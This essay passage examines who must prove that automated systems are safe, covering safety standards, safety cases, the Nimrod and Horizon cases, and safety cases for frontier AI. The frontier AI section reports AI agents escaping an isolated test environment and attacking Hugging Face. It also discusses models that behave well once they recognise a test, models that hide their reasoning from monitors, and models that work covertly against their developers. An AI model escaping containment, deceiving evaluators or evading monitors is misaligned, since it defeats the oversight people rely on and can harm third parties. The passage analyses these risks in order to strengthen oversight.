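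The traffic light gave the doctors a reason to doubt particular recommendations. This may explain why it helped, even though Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's own confidence or explanations made no significant difference across their experiments. But the trial used planted errors, so it did not test mistakes that language models might share. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, and doctors who saw a green light 99 times out of 100 might stop looking at it. Since the warning came from other machines, part of the improvement may be due to better automatic checking rather than better supervision.

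Changing the order of work has had more limited success. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining the diagnoses of AI and 70 clinicians. *AI Consilium* reports that the clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

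Designers could also divide the task in advance, so that the person does only the parts that people do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than 100, that tried this. On average, the person and computer together slightly outperformed whichever of them did better alone, but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

Redesign can't help if the operator has no time to supervise. Bainbridge thought that when a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. She wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

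## Who must show that a system is safe: standards, safety cases and the courts

Bainbridge's advice not to build a dangerous process without a reliable automatic response leaves open who has to show that the response is reliable. The weak claim has practical consequences here, because the burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence about a system is inadequate. The system stays switched off if its builder has the burden, but keeps running if the burden is on people who doubt it.

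On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. They feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters, but they had no data from a launch in such cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that in earlier reviews they had needed to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show it was unsafe. They couldn't, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The launch went ahead, and seven astronauts died. The engineers' data would have been enough to stop it under the usual rule that a launch must be shown to be safe.

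Safety standards mostly put the burden of proof on the builder, though they differ about what the builder has to show. English criminal courts put it on the person who disputes the computer's reliability.

### Failure rates and lists of techniques

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that use electronics and computers. Engineers who follow it estimate how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level is a band of failure rates, measured in failures per demand for functions that seldom act, such as a reactor trip, and in dangerous failures per hour for those that act often or all the time.

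| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Chance of dangerous failure per hour | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 300 million |
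| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The last two columns apply to software that already has a record of use. They show the failure-free history needed for 95 per cent confidence, which follows from the formula 3/r, where r is the failure rate at the strict end of each band. Daniels and Tudor take these figures from an annex to the standard, which offers them as guidance, not a requirement. Sizewell B was designed before the standard existed, but its computers, at one failure in 1,000 demands, would be at the strict end of SIL 2, and its fixed circuits would be at the strict end of SIL 3.

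New software has no such record, so the standard also contains tables of techniques for specifying, writing and checking programs. The tables mark techniques as recommended or highly recommended at each level, and the recommendations get stricter as the level rises. A company often supports its claim to SIL 3 by showing that its programmers used the techniques listed for that level. But nobody has shown that using them produces software that meets the SIL 3 failure rate of between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands.

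The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although it acknowledges elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Aircraft software without a failure rate

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, gives no numerical guarantee of reliability. Engineers assign software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

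| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

One objective is that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it. For 30 of the objectives at level A, someone other than the author must do the checking. According to the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Omitting the rate is more honest than giving one that nobody can check, but it means the engineers who assess the whole aircraft have no failure rate for its software.

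Level A also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the requirement is to unlock the thrust reversers only if the landing gear is compressed on both the left and the right. Three tests are enough, one with both sides compressed, one with only the left and one with only the right. The reversers should unlock in the first and stay locked in the other two. The third case occurred at Warsaw, where the A320 landed on its right wheels first. A program that kept the reversers locked would pass that test, because the tester takes the expected result from the requirement.

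The best evidence that these activities work is the airliner safety record that Daniels and Tudor cite. The record covers a great deal of flying, since about 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021, but it leaves out accidents caused by bad requirements, which Daniels and Tudor accept are the weak point. In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 ran off a runway, killing 199 people. Its pilot had moved only one thrust lever into reverse, but the software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before it would slow the aircraft fully.

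We can't tell from the record which activities were responsible, or whether the stricter levels achieve more. In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported on static analysis of military aircraft software whose developers had already followed the previous version of the standard. His team found no significant difference between levels A and B in the number of mistakes that remained. Few of these mistakes were dangerous, so their number doesn't directly measure safety, but one would expect the extra work at level A to make some measurable difference.

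Daniels and Tudor also describe a trial at the University of Warwick in 2018. Researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six pieces of car software, which people then checked using three different methods. All three methods found the planted errors. Modelworks, a tool based on formal proof, took 60 to 80 per cent less time and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company sells Modelworks, and the trial measured how quickly people found errors, not how often the software failed in service.

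Regulators disagree about whether good development is enough. At a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not accept good development as the only protection against losing all the flight controls at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration took a different view. Daniels and Tudor object that EASA relied on a draft it had never formally issued and on a paper that had since been withdrawn. Their criticism of those sources is fair, but EASA's caution is reasonable because nobody could survive such a failure and little is known about what each development activity contributes.

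### A safety case for a drug pump

A safety case requires the builder to explain why the system is safe, rather than complete a list of activities. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and its nuclear industry was already using them.

Suppose a company makes a pump in which a motor slowly empties a syringe of painkiller. More than 10 ml in an hour could kill a patient. The company claims that the pump will never deliver more than that on a hospital ward. It argues that a separate circuit counts the motor's turns and cuts the power after 100 turns in any hour, enough to deliver 10 ml, so the patient is safe even if the software goes wrong. As evidence, it cites tests in which its engineers made the software run the motor too long 3,000 times and the circuit cut the power every time.

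Then a nurse asks what happens if someone fits a wider syringe. With a syringe of twice the cross-section, 100 turns deliver 20 ml. The 3,000 tests were sound and the circuit does what the company said, but the claim is false. Another 3,000 tests with the usual syringe would not reveal the problem.

People who write safety cases call this kind of doubt a defeater. The company could redesign the holder so that a wider syringe doesn't fit, and add evidence that nurses can't force it in. It could also narrow the claim to wards that stock only the right syringe, but patients' safety would then depend on the hospital's purchasing department.

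The safety case was useful here because the nurse could see from it what the claim depended on. A certificate stating that the programmers had used the techniques for SIL 3 would not have prompted her question. But she still had to think of the question herself, and if nobody on the ward had read the safety case, it would have looked complete.

Deciding when a safety case is good enough is also difficult. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations found in 1997 that a case acceptable in one British industry might not be acceptable in another. It wanted regulators to define an "adequate" case, and the definition to cover both the estimated risk and how much confidence people could have in that estimate. It also advised that no safety case should require software to be more reliable than anyone could demonstrate, a level it described as "quite modest". Designers can follow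 this advice by giving the software less to do, as at Sizewell B.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft with no fire detector. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

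Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the accident and published his findings in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", but did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

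The main reason he gave was that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They then produced the safety case documents to confirm this assumption. He warned that safety cases could become self-fulfilling, and proposed calling them "risk cases". He also wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the aircraft.

The fire had nothing to do with software, but the safety case failed for reasons that weren't specific to fuel pipes and could apply to computers too. The ministry had required the builder to prove safety and had hired an independent checker to review the result, but neither precaution works if the checker doesn't read the safety case.

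### Whether safety cases encourage wishful thinking

Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case method itself encourages confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Designers already believe their system is safe, she wrote, so safety specialists are most useful when they try to show that it is unsafe. She also found very little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. She contrasted them with SUBSAFE, a programme of strict rules and inspections that the US Navy began after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

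The comparison with SUBSAFE offers some support but does not settle the question. Submarine hulls and valves change slowly, so the Navy can learn which rules work, whereas a regulator would struggle to write detailed rules for a new kind of software. Leveson's point about bias is stronger, and the Nimrod is a good example of it.

Robin Bloomfield of City University in London and John Rushby of SRI International accepted much of this criticism. In 2020 they proposed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0. Its writers and assessors must look for defeaters, record each one in the case, and either answer it or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Assessors may also write a case for the opposite conclusion. The aim is a justification so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it.

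Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure, like the multiplier for a missile alarm, divides the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the pump is safe with any syringe. The 3,000 tests with the usual syringe would have had the same results whether or not the pump was safe with a wider one, so the ratio is 1 and the tests provide no evidence on this question. If a safe pump were certain to pass a test with a wide syringe and an unsafe pump had only a one in 20 chance, passing that test would multiply the odds that the pump is safe by 20.

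This works well against wishful thinking about evidence that people already have. It helps less with doubts that nobody has raised, and the developer still usually writes the case and the first list of defeaters. The probabilities also depend on someone's judgement. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that several earlier methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results. This is a reason to use such figures to find weak evidence rather than treat the final number as a measurement.

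### Cars and aircraft that learn

The testing rule for level A would be a weak check on a neural network. The program that runs the network consists mostly of additions and multiplications and makes few decisions, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers, of which there may be millions.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning moves much of the evidence for safety from the code to the data. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their training data represent those conditions. They must also test the system on separate data and estimate how far the results will hold for inputs it has not seen. The guidance covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

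The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a company to write a safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It lists many hazards and mistakes for the company to consider, some of them drawn from what other developers overlooked, but does not set a pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for an argument backed by evidence.

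The list in UL 4600 is useful because it raises doubts that a company might overlook or prefer to avoid. But the strength of a safety case still depends on what it claims. Waymo's injury record would support a claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not a claim that they obey the law near stopped school buses. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but a company in the United States does not need a federal regulator to approve its safety case before putting its cars on the road.

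### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A safety case is harder to write for a frontier model than for a pump, because nobody can list everything the model can do or everything people will use it for.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before they develop it and again before they deploy it. Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments a developer might use: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.

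An incident in July 2026 weakened the argument from control. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The escape would have defeated a safety case that depended only on isolation, no matter how many earlier tests had found no way out.

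Anthropic had published a partial example in October 2025, a report in which it concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. The report grew out of Anthropic's commitment, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

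On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models improve. The guidelines cover training but not using the model inside the company or releasing it, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

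The evidence has to cover three layers of protection. First, staff and AI agents check the training tasks for ways to cheat, to show that training hasn't rewarded bad behaviour. Second, the company attacks its own isolated environments, partly by having its models try to get out, to show that the model can't escape. The third layer is live monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the monitors must catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and the training run stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

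Each layer has an obvious defeater. A high score on known kinds of misbehaviour is weak evidence about unknown kinds, just as tests with one syringe are weak evidence about another. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers measure how often models recognise tests and set a limit above which the run can't continue. The guidelines also recommend withholding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning from the monitors.

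The review procedure for a case addresses Leveson's criticism. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the case, the company pauses all affected runs.

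All of these people work for OpenAI, though, and a veto delays their employer's work and costs it money. The company did hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because of its behaviour in internal tests, so its staff can say no. By contrast, Nuclear Electric could not start Sizewell B until an inspectorate outside the company accepted its safety case. The Business Times reports in *‘Time for trial and error is over’* that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and called for safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

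Outsiders have since gained some access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

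The claim about detection matters most, because the evidence for at least two of the others depends on it. If a model could hide its reasoning and its actions, no one could tell from a record with no observed attempts whether the model had tried.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that these terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors will know far more than the public, but these terms don't give them the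 power to stop a training run.

The European Commission has more power. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developers of the largest general-purpose models and, as a last resort, restrict a model's sale in the European Union. That gives it some control over release but much less over training, when OpenAI's guidelines apply. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The proposal left open how this would be enforced and what part governments would play.

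Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own safety standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A shared standard would at least make it harder for a company to set itself easy requirements. But IEC 61508 and DO-178C drew on decades of ordinary engineering, and even meeting them doesn't show how reliable the resulting software is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

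### The presumption in English courts

From 1986 to 2000, English criminal law also put the burden of proof on whoever relied on the computer. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer's records inadmissible unless the party using them could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that misuse of the computer had made them inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the records.

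The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule in 1997. It thought section 69 was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex and formed networks, and could exclude good evidence for no useful reason. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

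Courts then fell back on an old presumption that machines such as traffic lights were working properly unless there was evidence that they were not. In her foreword to a later review, quoted in EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, the justice minister Sarah Sackman summarised the result as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

In 1999, the Post Office began to equip its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches and generally had to cover any shortfall in the accounts. The Post Office prosecuted many of those who couldn't, usually bringing the case itself.

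In October 2015, a computer fault in Dalmellington, Scotland, made cash seem to disappear. A subpostmaster was recording the delivery of £8,000 to a small branch when the screen froze. She pressed "enter" several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, making a total of £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Staff corrected this error, but a shortfall caused by a computer looks just like theft, although the Law Commission had assumed that computer errors would be recognisable as errors.

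Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). The yearly rate rose roughly sevenfold, starting when the Post Office introduced Horizon. The Post Office could have argued that the new system was better at catching thieves. Because courts presumed that computers worked correctly, it did not have to show that this, rather than faults in Horizon, explained the rise.

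A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence in such cases. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts 50 times a year, and the computer creates a serious false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. It gets 99.99 per cent of them right but still produces 50 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 50 serious shortfalls a year, half of the total are computer errors. Prosecutors never see the hundreds of thousands of correct balances, so the computer's general reliability is much weaker evidence of theft than they might think.

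Defendants could in principle rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records they needed to do so. In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before her trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a fault that produced false balances in about 60 branches, but nobody told her lawyers.

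In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024.

Keeping section 69 might not have prevented all this, because a determined prosecutor could often have satisfied it with a witness who said the computer had been working. Fujitsu's employees still gave such assurances in statements for Horizon trials after the section was repealed. Defendants lacked access to the records of known faults, which neither section 69 nor the rule that replaced it guaranteed.

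A group that included Ladkin, Littlewood and the lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a remedy in 2021. Anyone relying on a computer's records would first have to disclose its known faults, how its owner dealt with them, and whether its developers had followed a suitable standard. If these documents were missing or revealed a serious problem, that party would have to prove the records reliable. This resembles a very short safety case, and it places the burden on the side with access to the evidence. It would mean little extra work for the owner of a well-run system, who should already have the documents.

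On 21 January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a review, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked whether the presumption was still "fit for purpose". The Ministry wanted to treat routine digital material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, differently from software-generated evidence, because requiring proof for every text message could slow down many trials. Breathalysers also run on software, so the distinction may be hard to defend. The call for evidence closed on 15 April (Mason, 2025).

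In July 2025 the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report, on the harm to the people involved. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, published later, still described the presumption as the current law and called for urgent reform. It also cited reports in August that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own software that had caused evidence to be lost or appear lost. In October the Ministry of Justice listed its call for evidence simply as closed.

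Reversing the presumption would not be enough for systems that learn. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the rule that replaced it are outdated, because police now use software that outputs probabilities, including facial recognition. Suppose a facial recognition system compares a crime-scene photograph with a million others and wrongly reports a match once in 100,000 comparisons. It will produce about ten false matches while working as designed. A court that asks only whether the computer was working properly will not detect these errors.
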